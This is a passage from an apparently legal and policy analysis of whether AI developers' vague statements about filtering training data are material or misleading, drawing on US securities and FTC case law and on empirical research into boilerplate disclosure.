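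Some lawyers favour a stricter test, under which a fact is material only if it goes to "the very essence of the bargain". Justice Clarence Thomas applied it in a separate opinion in *Kousisis* and doubted that the supplier promise would pass, because the contracts were for repairing bridges. Under this test, a developer could argue that the health service bought a general-purpose model and received one.

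The Court did not decide in *Kousisis* which materiality test applies. SCOTUSblog expects the government to keep accepting the stricter test in fraud prosecutions. Benedetto, McHale and Schapiro write in *Escobar at Ten* (2026) that the questions *Escobar* left open are still important.

The ordinary materiality test suits model documentation better than the essence-of-the-bargain test. The lead defendant in *Kousisis* received nearly six years in prison, and a penalty that severe is a good reason to reserve fraud convictions for lies about the essence of the bargain. A developer that left a material fact out of a model card could usually correct the omission by adding a sentence. The essence of the bargain is also hard to identify when a developer sells one model for medicine, moderation and programming.

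### Uses the developer cannot foresee

Under Section 538, a fact is material if a reasonable person would care about it, or if the speaker knows or has reason to know that the recipient would. Developers therefore don't have to anticipate every use of their models. If someone uses a chatbot to catalogue Victorian medical erotica, it would be unfair to blame a developer who never imagined that use for failing to mention that a filter removed most of the text on that subject.

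Developers usually know what kinds of people use their models, even if they don't know about individual projects. A developer that advertises to hospitals, or writes usage rules about medical advice, has reason to know that health services use its models. The same is true of other users, such as moderation firms and software companies. Customers can also tell the developer what matters to them. Once a hospital has asked whether a filter removed virology material, the developer can no longer claim it didn't know this mattered to the hospital.

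The objection is stronger for developers that publish their weights, because they may never learn who downloaded the model. But they can still describe what they removed without predicting who will need it. A developer could write "we deleted every page containing any word on this list, about 8% of documents" without thinking of sexual health or hate speech, and both users would learn what they needed.

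Describing the removed text in this way also reduces the risk of burying readers in trivial detail. A developer with 20 filters and 30 known classes of user would have 600 combinations, and a separate note on each would be unreadable. But most combinations are unimportant, and a single fact often serves several classes. The developer still has to use judgment and will sometimes leave out something that a user needed. In *TSC*, the Court resolved doubts about omitted facts in favour of shareholders, partly because managers controlled what went into the statement. Developers likewise control their model cards, so they should generally include a fact when they are unsure whether users need it.

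### People who never chose the model

Materiality depends on a reader with a decision to make, but models also affect people who never see the documentation. Suppose a woman posts a film review like the one that automated systems flagged in the 2026 audit, and a forum's moderation software deletes it because the software's model learned too little about friendly uses of a reclaimed slur. She didn't choose the model, and no test in the table of legal rules was written for someone in her position.

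Sometimes the buyer's interests protect people who write harmless posts. A moderation firm that deletes too many of these posts may lose customers, so it has a commercial reason to care about the word list. But a forum owner might prefer to delete too much, because an advertiser who sees one real slur may leave, while someone whose review is deleted probably won't complain. As a buyer, the owner could then reasonably regard the filter's effect on that reviewer as unimportant.

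European sustainability reporting uses a concept called double materiality, which covers people in her position. Under the EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022, a company has to report on a social or environmental matter if it materially affects the company's finances or if the company's activities materially affect people or the environment. A factory's pollution of a river can therefore be material even if it costs the factory nothing. Companies judge an effect on people by how serious it is, how many people it reaches and how hard it would be to put right, and also by how likely it is if it hasn't happened yet.

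A developer that applied double materiality to filtering would disclose some facts that no customer asked for. One example is that C4's word list removed a much larger share of documents in African American English than in White-aligned English. The buyer of a coding assistant might reasonably ignore that gap, but it could affect how well other products serve people who write in African American English. Researchers, journalists and regulators could use the figures on those people's behalf.

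The comparison with pollution is imperfect. An inspector can measure chemicals in a river, but the share of documents deleted doesn't measure harm to anyone. Later training might repair the damage or make it worse, and most developers haven't tested which. Double materiality would also require developers to report more facts. Companies have complained about the cost of sustainability reporting, and in 2025 the EU began to reduce the number of companies that must report. For filtering, a more practical duty would cover only the effects on groups that a developer has already measured or could measure cheaply, such as the share of each dialect that a filter removes.

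## When a vague filtering statement is misleading

A developer can leave out a material fact without misleading anyone. The developer in the earlier example, which filtered with a list of sexual terms and slurs, would be silent if it published nothing about filtering and vague if it wrote "we processed our data using a variety of methods". If it wrote "we kept all medical text", the statement would be false. "We filtered harmful content" is harder to classify. It is literally true, because the list caught many harmful pages, but it could lead a sexual-health service to believe that advice on contraception was still in the training data. It would then be a half-truth, a literally true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out.

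### Silence and half-truths

American securities law treats silence and half-truths very differently. In the Supreme Court case *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), Macquarie owned a business that stored fuel. According to the investor who sued, the business mainly stored an oil that typically contains close to 3% sulphur. A United Nations agency had set a 0.5% cap on sulphur in shipping fuel, starting in 2020, and Macquarie didn't discuss the cap in its offering documents. In February 2018 Macquarie announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for that oil had declined, and its share price fell by about 41%.

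The investor argued that a separate rule required Macquarie to report known trends, so its silence was itself misleading. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument. Under the anti-fraud rule in the case, a company has to add facts only when something it has already said would otherwise mislead. The Court gave the example of a child who eats a whole cake. He tells his parents a half-truth if he says he had dessert, but not if he says nothing.

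By the same reasoning, a developer that didn't disclose the purpose of its data cleaning would break California's law, but its silence wouldn't be a half-truth. The decision is less help with vague statements. A vague sentence about filtering gives readers some information, even if very little, so it isn't silence, and the Supreme Court declined to say when a statement is misleading as a half-truth.

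### Puffery and opinions

Courts call a statement puffery when it is praise or assurance so general that no reasonable reader would rely on it. The most helpful precedent for a developer defending a vague statement is probably *Singh v. Cigna Corporation*, a 2019 ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. The health insurer Cigna told investors that it had "established policies and procedures to comply with applicable requirements". Over the next two years, the agency that oversees Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, sent Cigna more than 75 notices of breaches. It then suspended Cigna from enrolling Medicare customers.

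The judges thought the sentence too generic for a reasonable investor to treat as a promise that Cigna was obeying the rules, and Cigna had surrounded it with warnings about how complex and changeable those rules were. The judges contrasted this with an earlier case against Jinkosolar, a Chinese company that had told investors about its pollution equipment and its environmental teams on duty 24 hours a day. The same court had allowed investors to rely on that description.

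*Singh* doesn't protect every general statement. In *In re Signet Jewelers Ltd. Sec. Litig.* (2019), a trial judge in the Southern District of New York refused to dismiss claims based on a jeweller's code of conduct. The judge found that *Singh* doesn't make such codes automatically immaterial, according to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *Southern District Of New York Denies Motion For Judgment On The Pleadings*.

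"We filtered harmful content" is about as generic as Cigna's sentence. Cigna's investors treated a sentence about procedures as a promise about results, and a buyer who took the filtering sentence as a guarantee that the model was safe would be making the same mistake. But the sexual-health service could be misled without making that mistake, just by taking "harmful" in its ordinary sense as a description of the text the developer removed.

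Deciding what is harmful is partly a matter of opinion, and opinions can mislead too. In the Supreme Court case *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), a pharmacy company had told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. The government later sued it over alleged kickbacks. The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong, but that readers may reasonably infer the speaker had some basis for it. A company that writes "we believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer could therefore mislead readers. But the company could leave out a junior lawyer's doubts about a practice if six senior lawyers had approved it.

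Suppose a developer writes that it believes its filter removes harmful content accurately. Readers would expect the developer to have checked some of the removed text. If nobody had, or if somebody had and found that half the sample was medical advice, the statement would mislead readers about the basis for the developer's belief. It wouldn't be misleading just because one engineer objected to otherwise good test results.

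Justice Antonin Scalia thought the majority read too much into statements of opinion. In his view, a listener can infer only that an expert did as much checking as the expert considered sufficient. By that standard, a developer that honestly thought a quick look was enough would mislead nobody. The majority replied that a company knows things about its own business that an ordinary investor can't find out. That reply is even more persuasive for training data, which almost nobody outside the company can inspect.

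Both decisions give developers a reason to stay vague. The detail in Jinkosolar's statements exposed it to the lawsuit, and the Supreme Court noted in *Omnicare* that readers assume a specific opinion rests on more research than a general one. The Court didn't expect companies to stop volunteering useful opinions, because sellers have strong reasons to promote what they sell. But developers have little incentive to promote their filtering as long as buyers see much the same phrase from all of them and can't compare them.

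### Which laws cover model documentation

Securities rules do not themselves govern model documentation such as model cards. The rule in *Macquarie* covers statements in connection with buying or selling securities, and the one in *Omnicare* covers the registration statement a company files before offering shares. If a listed developer repeated its filtering claims to shareholders, the shareholders might be able to sue under these rules, but a hospital that had only bought access to the model could not.

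The cases are still useful because they show how judges think people read incomplete statements. In *Omnicare*, the Supreme Court drew on the common law of misrepresentation, which also covers ordinary sales. A hospital could use that law against a developer, but to prove fraud it would generally have to show that the developer knew the statement was misleading or didn't care whether it was, while the investors in *Omnicare* didn't have to prove intent to deceive. Competitors can also sue over false advertising under the federal Lanham Act, and states have consumer protection laws. In Europe, the consumer directive covers private buyers, and a separate directive protects businesses against misleading advertising.

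Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive practices in commerce, is the most promising American law for challenging vague filtering statements. The FTC doesn't have to show that a seller intended to deceive or that anyone was deceived. It considers the "net impression" of the whole document, a test it repeated in the Federal Register (2016). On Listerine's label, for example, a mention of colds and sore throats came immediately after the claim that the mouthwash killed germs by the million. The FTC concluded that the two phrases together conveyed that Listerine could prevent or treat colds.

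Under the FTC's approach, a seller is responsible for a false meaning that reasonable buyers take from a statement, even if only a significant minority of them take it that way. Accurate fine print may not correct a misleading headline, so a developer couldn't count on a technical appendix to correct a misleading statement on its model card.

Under the FTC's policy, a developer that leaves out a fact isn't always being deceptive, even if buyers would benefit from knowing it. The FTC may also want evidence of what buyers believe. It once dismissed a complaint against a seller of unmarked craft goods in Alaska because nobody had shown that shoppers assumed Alaska Natives had made them by hand.

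Even silence can violate section 5 if it is unfair. The FTC requires sellers who advertise home insulation to give a figure for how well it works, measured by a set method. It based this rule on unfairness because buyers could not protect themselves without a standard measurement. Buyers of AI models similarly lack a standard measurement of how well filters work, though the FTC would have to show that these buyers suffer a substantial injury.

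### Actions over exaggerated AI claims

American regulators have already punished companies for exaggerating what their AI does, including how it uses data. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, announced settlements with two investment advisers. The SEC (2024) found that Delphia had claimed to use its clients' collective data "to make our artificial intelligence smarter" without having the AI capabilities it described, and that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, and neither admitted nor denied the findings.

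The FTC has brought at least two cases involving claims about training data. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, of falsely claiming to have trained the software on millions of faces. According to the FTC, the company had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images. Even if the variants brought the number of images into the millions, most buyers would have taken "millions of faces" to mean millions of people. The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision had no evidence for its claim of "zero gender or racial bias", and later finalised an order against the company.

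The case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, is closer to the problem of filtering. Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* (2025) quotes the company's claim that its detector was "[t]rained on online blogs, wikipedia, essays, and more". The FTC alleged that the model had actually been trained on abstracts of scholarly articles. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but the FTC cited independent tests in which the tool was right only 53% of the time on general text. According to the analysis in the Federal Register (2025), Workado's users were submitting marketing copy. They needed to know what the training data lacked, just as a hospital would need to know if a filter had removed virology from a model's training data.

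The FTC held Workado responsible even though it hadn't trained the model and had relied on test results that the model's developers published. The final order requires Workado to have and keep reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work. A downstream user that tells customers a model was "filtered for safety" could also be held responsible if that claim misleads them.

None of these cases was about what a company had filtered out. They all ended in settlements, so no judge ruled on the regulators' reading of the claims. The false statements about data were also specific enough for regulators to compare with the facts. If Workado had written only that it trained on "a variety of text", the FTC could still have challenged the 98% claim, but it would have had a much weaker case about the training data.

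### A four-step test

These rules suggest a way to decide whether a vague filtering statement is misleading. It is misleading if all four of the following are true:

1. A reasonable reader would infer something definite from it.
2. The inference is false.
3. The truth would matter to a decision the reader has to make.
4. The reader couldn't cheaply have found out the truth.

The first three steps closely follow the FTC's definition of deception. The last is based on whether buyers have other sources for the missing information, which the FTC asks about omissions. The FTC treats this as one factor among several, and a seller can break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. Requiring that buyers have no other source is therefore generous to developers. That seems fair for half-truths, since every short statement leaves something out, but a developer that lies about its filter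 shouldn't be excused because the lie is easy to check.

The statement "we filtered harmful content" would mislead the health service if the developer's word list worked like the one for C4. The service would infer that the removed text was mostly harmful, which is probably false, because most of the pages sampled from C4's removals were not largely sexual. If the service had known this, it would have tested the model's advice on contraception. Without knowing, it would have had to test every subject it cares about, which it didn't have the resources to do.

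A company buying a coding assistant might draw the same false inference, but none of its decisions depend on it, so the sentence doesn't mislead the company in any way that matters.

The first step is the easiest to dispute. Some buyers may know that filters make many mistakes and read "harmful content" as "whatever the software flagged". A survey could settle this by showing buyers the sentence and asking how much of the removed text they think was harmless. The argument would fail if nearly all of them guessed half or more, but if a quarter guessed almost none, the FTC could reasonably call that a significant minority.

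### The six statements

The table applies the test to the six numbered statements from the survey of current disclosures. It relies on what the developers have published, so new facts about their filters could change the results.

| No. | Statement | What a reasonable reader would infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI, "a variety of techniques" | OpenAI processes data for performance and accuracy, not safety | Fails to inform, narrowly |
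| 2 | xAI, "filtered for quality and safety" | Some filter had safety as its aim | Fails to inform |
| 3 | Anthropic, "deduplication and classification" | Anthropic removed duplicates and used classifiers for something | Fails to inform |
| 4 | OpenAI, "may include automated filtering" | OpenAI screened for illegal content somehow | Fails to inform |
| 5 | OpenAI, "harmful or sensitive content" | The removed content was similar to the one example | Misleading if the classifiers removed much lawful material |
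| 6 | Swiss National AI Institute, "toxic documents" | The filter covered all the data | Misleading to non-technical readers if the exemption still applies |

Statements 2, 3 and 4 fail at the first step. A hospital that reads any of them learns almost nothing about what is missing from the model, and can see this. The small difference between "filtered for safety" and "filtered harmful content" matters here, because the first states only the developer's aim, while the second describes the text it removed.

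The word "may" in statement 4 is a clear enough warning that OpenAI might not have used all four methods, though some readers will assume it did. A downstream user also has little reason to care whether OpenAI caught illegal files by keyword or by fingerprint.

Statement 1 comes closest to being misleading. A reader could fairly conclude from it that safety wasn't a purpose of OpenAI's filtering, which the company's European summaries contradict. This goes beyond the silence in *Macquarie* because OpenAI made a statement about purpose. The statement passes only because of the last step, since anyone can read the European summaries for free. A regulator that gave less weight to other sources might reasonably call it misleading.

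Statement 5 is more informative than the first four and more likely to mislead. As with the Listerine label, the words next to the broad phrase affect how people read it. OpenAI's one example is sexual material involving a minor, so a health service would probably assume that the rest of the category is comparably bad. That assumption would be false if the classifiers also removed a lot of sex education or medical discussion, and the service would have no easy way to find out. Such filters tend to catch many harmless pages, so it is quite likely that the classifiers did remove a lot of this material, but OpenAI hasn't published the figures that would confirm it. The word "sensitive" gives OpenAI some defence, because a careful reader might take it to include lawful text.

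Statement 6 is the most specific of the six, but it could also mislead readers. If the exemption for educational web pages still applies, the statement is a half-truth, and a school would be especially likely to care about those pages. An engineer could probably find the exemption in the code that the institute links to, but a head teacher couldn't. The institute could fix this by adding one sentence about the exemption, while the other developers would have to add much more to make their statements useful.

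### Recurring failures

Undefined categories are the most common problem. DeepSeek's "contentious content" and the Beam developers' "not safe for work" could each refer to very different kinds of pages. Readers tend to interpret such phrases using the first examples they think of, which are usually extreme. A developer can prevent this by saying how it handled a borderline case, such as whether it kept sex education pages.

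Developers also imply that their filters caught more than they did. "We removed harmful content" sounds as if none is left, although even a strict filter misses some. The word "reduce", which OpenAI uses in statement 5, is more accurate.

A filter may cover only one language or one stage of training. Suppose a developer runs an English-language classifier on a collection that is one-third Spanish and writes that it "filtered the training data for hate speech". A moderation firm in Mexico would reasonably expect the filter to have covered the Spanish text. Moonshot filtered only the data used after pretraining, so "we filtered our training data" would have misled its customers about what the model was trained on.

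Neutral labels can hide a contested choice. "Data cleaning" implies that the developer removed only junk, and "quality filtering" implies that the filter measured quality. GPT-3's quality filter favored fan fiction over Pulitzer-winning drama, which few readers would guess from the label. Under *Omnicare*, a reader might infer that a developer who claims to have kept "high-quality" text had a reasonable basis for calling it that. If the only basis was that the text resembled pages Reddit users had linked to, the developer should say so.

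Finally, a sentence that is accurate for one model can be wrong for its successor if the developer changes the filter and keeps the wording. OpenAI's identical sentences for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra may be accurate for both, but a customer who compared the two documents would naturally conclude that nothing important had changed, and might skip tests it had run on the older model. In *Singh*, Cigna dropped its sentence about "policies and procedures" from the following year's report. The Second Circuit gave the change little weight, partly because Cigna had phrased everything so tentatively. Customers comparing model versions have more reason to care about such edits, because they need to decide what to retest.

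### Can an openly vague sentence deceive anyone?

Developers could reply that an openly vague sentence makes no promise, so it can't deceive anyone. *Singh* supports this argument, as does part of *Omnicare*, where the Court warned that investors can't win merely by showing that a company failed to reveal the basis for an opinion. A professional buyer who spends $200,000 without asking what "filtered for safety" means has been careless.

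This is a good defence of statements 2, 3 and 4. Their developers could have told readers far more, but failing to inform people is different from misleading them. If the public should have that information, lawmakers can require it without accusing anyone of deception. Treating every uninformative statement as deceptive would also push developers towards silence, which *Macquarie* suggests is often safer.

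The defence is weaker for "we filtered harmful content" and for statement 5, because even vague words have an ordinary meaning. People can argue about whether a violent news report is harmful, but nobody who works in sexual health would expect the word to cover a page on how to use a condom. A developer that deleted thousands of those pages can't fairly claim that "harmful" had no particular meaning.

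The developer also can't claim to have been open about the vagueness. Cigna surrounded its sentence with warnings that compliance was difficult and uncertain. A developer could do something similar by writing: "We removed text that our software scored as harmful. We don't publish the categories, and we know the filter also removed harmless text, including medical pages." This keeps the filter's design secret but lets the health service know what to ask. If the developer answers, the service can easily learn the truth. If it refuses, the service at least knows it has to test the model's medical knowledge or buy a different model.

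## What research on boilerplate shows about generic disclosure

Most vague statements about filtering don't violate laws against deception, because readers who learn almost nothing from a statement are rarely misled by it. The case for requiring more detail therefore depends on whether readers would use it. The best evidence comes from large-scale studies of generic wording in company reports and consumer contracts. Researchers call this wording boilerplate, meaning text so generic that another organisation could use it unchanged in its own documents.

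### How researchers measure boilerplate

Most of this research uses the annual reports that companies file with the SEC. Since 2005 the SEC has required a section on "risk factors", where each company describes the main things that could go wrong. Many companies face the same risks, such as recessions and lawsuits, so they can easily copy each other's wording.

Researchers can detect borrowing by measuring how similar documents are. Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2018), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, counted three-word phrases and treated a phrase as common if it appeared in 10 to 90% of the risk sections in an industry. A sentence counted as standardised if at least ten of its phrases, or at least a tenth of them, were common. xAI's sentence "Training data was curated and filtered for quality and safety" contains eight three-word phrases, five of which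 also appear in OpenAI's European summaries. If one developer in ten used those five phrases, the sentence would count as standardised.

Two documents can be equally vague without sharing any wording, so Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, counted specific details instead. Their software counts names of people, places and organisations, along with percentages, sums of money, dates and times, then divides the total by the number of words to give a specificity score. The average risk section scored 0.054, or about five specific details per 100 words. Accounting students also rated a sample of sections by hand, and their ratings correlated at 0.51 with the software's, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

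The table applies this measure to four invented sentences about filtering.

| Sentence | Particulars | Words | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We filtered harmful content." | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| "In March 2026 we removed 8% of Common Crawl documents containing any word on the Shutterstock list." | 4 | 17 | 0.24 |
| "In March 2026 our San Francisco team, working with Amazon, filtered harmful content." | 3 | 13 | 0.23 |
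| "We deleted every page containing a swear word, including pages of medical advice." | 0 | 13 | 0 |

The measure correctly separates "we filtered harmful content" from the sentence about the Shutterstock list. But the sentence about San Francisco scores almost as high, although a reader learns nothing about the filter from it. The sentence about swear words scores zero, although a sexual-health service would find it very useful. The software also ignores plain numbers, so a developer would get no credit for publishing its threshold or the number of words on its blocklist.

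A developer could raise this score by adding a few names and dates. The measure works better for comparing thousands of documents, where such distortions partly cancel out, than for judging one.

Standardised text isn't always vague. Cazier and colleagues found a correlation of only 22% between standardised wording and a lack of specificity. If every developer had to complete the sentence "we removed __% of our documents", their answers would be specific even though the wording would be nearly identical.

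### What specific wording does for investors

Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2014) found in *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* that riskier companies disclose more risk factors, and that companies give more space to the types of risk they face. Risk sections are therefore not pure boilerplate, and readers can learn something from a company's choice of subjects even if its sentences are vague. Similarly, a buyer learns a little when a developer mentions a harm filter at all.

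Hope and colleagues tested whether specific wording adds anything to this. For 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011, they measured how far the company's share price moved, compared with what they would normally expect, in the three days around the filing. They ignored whether the price rose or fell, because a detailed description of a risk can be better or worse news than investors feared.

The average movement was 4%. An increase in specificity of one standard deviation, a typical difference between companies, was associated with an extra 0.08 percentage points of movement. This effect is small, about one-fiftieth of the average. Trading volume also rose by about 2%.

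Companies that write specifically might differ from others in ways that also affect their share prices. To check, the researchers repeated the test for 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required risk sections, using the score from each company's 2006 report. They found no relationship, so a permanent difference between companies is a less likely explanation.

The evidence on analysts is more relevant to people who use AI models. Analysts at Morgan Stanley estimate what a share will be worth in a year if things go well, badly or as expected. If they understand a company's risks, their central estimate should tend to be further off when the gap between their good and bad cases is wide. In 627 observations, this was true of companies with highly specific risk sections but not of those with very generic ones. Specific wording seems to have helped the analysts judge how uncertain they should be. A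 hospital's technical staff need the same help when they decide how much to test a model. The analysts all worked for one bank, so the result may not apply elsewhere.

Figures, especially sums of money and dates, affected share prices more than names of people, places and organisations, which had no statistically significant effect. If readers of model documentation are similar, a developer would help them more by publishing the share of text it removed than by naming its classifier.

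Vague wording can also delay readers' understanding. In *Risk Factor Disclosures*, Filzen, McBrayer and Shannon (2023) studied companies that updated their risk sections between annual reports. Share prices reacted too little at first, mainly when an update was important but less specific about how the risk would affect the business. Professional analysts also underreacted to the same updates.

Investors can overlook information even when they have two versions of a document to compare. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) compared companies' reports with their own earlier ones. In their tests, buying shares in companies that had kept their wording and betting against those that had changed it earned up to 1.88% a month more than standard models predict. Changes in wording also predicted later earnings and bankruptcies, but share prices didn't react when the reports came out.

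The 1.88% comes from the most profitable version of the strategy, so it is a poor estimate of what a typical change is worth. But professional investors had money at stake and a full set of earlier reports, and they still missed changes that mattered. That is a good reason to doubt that customers will notice edits to a system card without help.

Specific wording can reassure readers as well as inform them. *Fruitless effort?*, which reports two experiments, found that nonprofessional investors judged a company more favourably when it described its risk management specifically than when it disclosed nothing about it. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments* reports other experiments, in which specific descriptions of a risk's causes made people more willing to invest because the uncertainty felt more knowable.

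A developer could exploit this by describing its classifiers and review teams at length while leaving out how much harmless text it deleted. Buyers might then trust the filter more, even though they know no more about what the model lacks.

### Why rules against boilerplate haven't ended it

Congress tried to discourage boilerplate by denying it legal protection. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 makes it harder for investors to sue over a forecast that turns out to be wrong if the company accompanied it with "meaningful" warnings. According to the congressional report on the Act, boilerplate warnings would not qualify for this protection, known as a safe harbour.

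Judges have been more likely to accept vague warnings than specific ones. Cazier and colleagues studied 144 lawsuits in which a judge had ruled on whether a company's warnings were adequate. A company at the 75th percentile for vagueness was 13.7% less likely to have its warnings ruled inadequate than one at the 25th percentile. In the same comparison for length, the company with longer warnings was 7.6% less likely to have them ruled inadequate.

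A vague warning covers more of the things that might go wrong, which probably explains much of its advantage. Some judges also used shortcuts. One approved a company's warnings because they were "virtually identical" to wording that an appeals court had accepted, and another noted that Motorola's warnings ran to more than eight pages. The vaguer warnings may have been better in some way the researchers didn't measure, so the results don't prove that vagueness itself caused the favorable rulings.

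Developers couldn't use this safe harbour for a filtering statement, because it protects forecasts and the statement describes something they have already done. But they would face a similar incentive if a regulator told them to be specific and then accepted whatever their competitors had written.

The details that readers value may not be the ones that create legal risk. Vague warnings did better in the lawsuits mainly because they contained fewer names, whereas investors responded mainly to figures. If the same were true of model documentation, publishing the share of text a developer removed would carry little legal risk. But both findings come from secondary analyses, and an incorrect figure could still create legal problems for a developer.

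The SEC's *Modernization of Regulation S–K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020) lets companies list risks that apply to almost any investment, but they must put them at the end of the risk factor section under a separate heading. If the section is longer than 15 pages, they must also provide a summary of no more than two pages. The rule makes generic text easier to skip without requiring officials to decide how specific each sentence should be.

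The rule hasn't made risk sections shorter. Deloitte and the University of Southern California reviewed 440 large companies that had each filed three annual reports since the change, and found that the sections grew at first and then levelled off (*Risk Factor Length Still Not Decreasing but Holding Stable*, 2023). Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, has called the sections "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers", according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform*. He blames companies' fear of lawsuits and has proposed a new safe harbour to reduce the length.

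Criticising individual companies seems to work better, and criticism of a prominent one can influence many others. SEC staff review company reports and send a comment letter when they find a problem. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, studied companies that had received no letter about their risk sections. After the SEC criticised the leading company in their industry, these companies disclosed more company-specific information the following year.

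Brown and colleagues also found that companies that became more specific were less likely to receive a letter from the SEC themselves. Cazier and colleagues, however, found that standard industry wording reduced the chance of a letter by about 0.5%. The results could both be right, because the two teams used different measures and Brown and colleagues looked at companies responding to a recent warning. The penalty for boilerplate appears to be small unless the SEC has just drawn attention to it.

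Companies copy bad disclosures as readily as good ones. Choi, Gulati, Liu and Pritchard studied how 3,000 companies wrote about Covid-19 between 2020 and 2023 and found widespread "follow the leader" copying of the earliest disclosures, according to the law firm Allen Matkins. California's training-data law could produce the same result if developers model their disclosures on OpenAI's and Anthropic's, as Goodwin expects.

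Companies have begun to write about AI in the same way. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned risks from AI rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024. Many of the disclosures were generic or said little about what the company was doing about the risk, so the information available to investors grew much less than the number of disclosures.

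### Who reads disclosures and what they infer

Specific wording helps only people who read it, and almost no consumers read contracts. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in 1,000 software shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most who opened it read only a small part.

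The shoppers who read the licence in this study were far too few to protect everyone else. Some economists had argued that a few careful readers could do so, because sellers would improve their terms to keep them. But a company with 10,000 shoppers would have had at most about 20 who even opened the licence, and it could have ignored them all.

People who read a disclosure may still not learn much from it. *Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation* (Reidenberg, Bhatia and colleagues, 2016) presents a way to score vagueness in privacy policies, based on conditions such as "as needed", generalisations such as "typically", verbs such as "may", and unspecified quantities such as "some". OpenAI's statement that its measures "may include automated filtering" would score as vague on this method.

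Researchers found that bank privacy notices based on a form drafted by US regulators were less vague than policies that companies had written freely. This suggests that a form with fixed questions would work better for filtering disclosures than a general instruction to be clear. A form can't guarantee useful answers, though. OpenAI wrote only "N/A" in the European template's optional field.

Economic theory suggests that readers could protect themselves by treating silence as bad news. Suppose sellers offer products of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, all equally common, and can prove their quality at no cost. Buyers who hear nothing from a seller assume an average quality of 3, so sellers at 4 and 5 disclose. Buyers then realise that the remaining silent sellers average only 2, so sellers at 3 disclose as well. That lowers the average to 1.5, so sellers at 2 also disclose. Only the worst sellers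 stay silent, and buyers know it. Economists call this unravelling, and if it worked reliably, mandatory disclosure would be unnecessary.

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether people treat silence as bad news. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or stay silent. The other player guessed the number. The guesser earned more for an accurate guess, and the player with the secret earned more when the guess was high.

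Players revealed high numbers and often withheld low ones, as the theory predicts for the early steps. But silence never became a reliable sign of the lowest number, because many guessers weren't suspicious enough. Players with low numbers therefore profited by staying silent. Guessers became more sceptical when they learned the true number after each round.

Vague statements more closely resemble the reports in another experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, *Complex Disclosure* (2022). Players had to report their number truthfully but could make the report needlessly hard to work out. They chose complex reports more than half the time, and benefited because readers made systematic mistakes. Requiring truthful disclosure wasn't enough to inform readers when players could choose the format.

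Another obstacle to unravelling is that users disagree about which filter is best. A parent choosing a homework assistant might prefer a strict filter for sexual content, while a sexual-health service might prefer none. Because buyers would rank filters differently, they can't assume that a developer that says nothing has the worst one. Vague statements are also so common that a buyer who rejected every developer using them would have few models left.

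### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure usually fails and that lawmakers keep using it because it is cheap and hard to oppose. In their account, disclosure works only if lawmakers choose the right facts, companies explain them well, and readers notice, understand and use them, and these steps rarely all succeed.

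They also think the problem gets worse as disclosure laws accumulate. A person might read one carefully written notice, but not the hundreds that arrive from banks, websites and doctors. Better writing can't solve this, because every additional notice leaves people with less attention for the rest. They argue that most people would rather have advice than data. A company that has disclosed a problem can also blame customers who didn't read about it, while lawmakers may feel they no longer need to fix it.

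Developers could publish long technical appendices about their filtering that nobody opens, and governments could then treat the matter as settled. Requiring developers to describe their filters also wouldn't restore any deleted text.

One reply is that disclosure can change how a company behaves, regardless of who reads it. A developer that must publish how many medical pages its filter deletes has to count them first, and some developers would probably adjust the filter once they saw the number. Jin and Leslie (2003) found a similar effect after Los Angeles restaurants had to display hygiene grades. Inspection scores improved, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%.

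The evidence for that example is weaker than it once seemed. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined it and attributed the apparent health benefit to a salmonella outbreak that had raised hospital admissions in southern California before grading began. Restaurants may still have become cleaner, but inspectors may also have graded more generously once a low grade could hurt a business.

The other main reply is that a disclosure can help ordinary people even if they don't read it. Journalists, researchers and consumer groups can turn technical facts into the advice that Ben-Shahar and Schneider think people want. Stranisci and Hardmeier could compare seven filters because developers had described them in enough detail. A table of removal rates is more useful to a specialist than a simplified summary, so a disclosure written for everyone may not serve any group well.

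Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism is most persuasive for disclosures to consumers, who face many small decisions and gain little from studying any one of them. It is much weaker for a company choosing a model it will spend $200,000 on. But it is still a good reason to require few facts, since even a professional buyer may have to compare several models.

### How far the evidence applies to AI models

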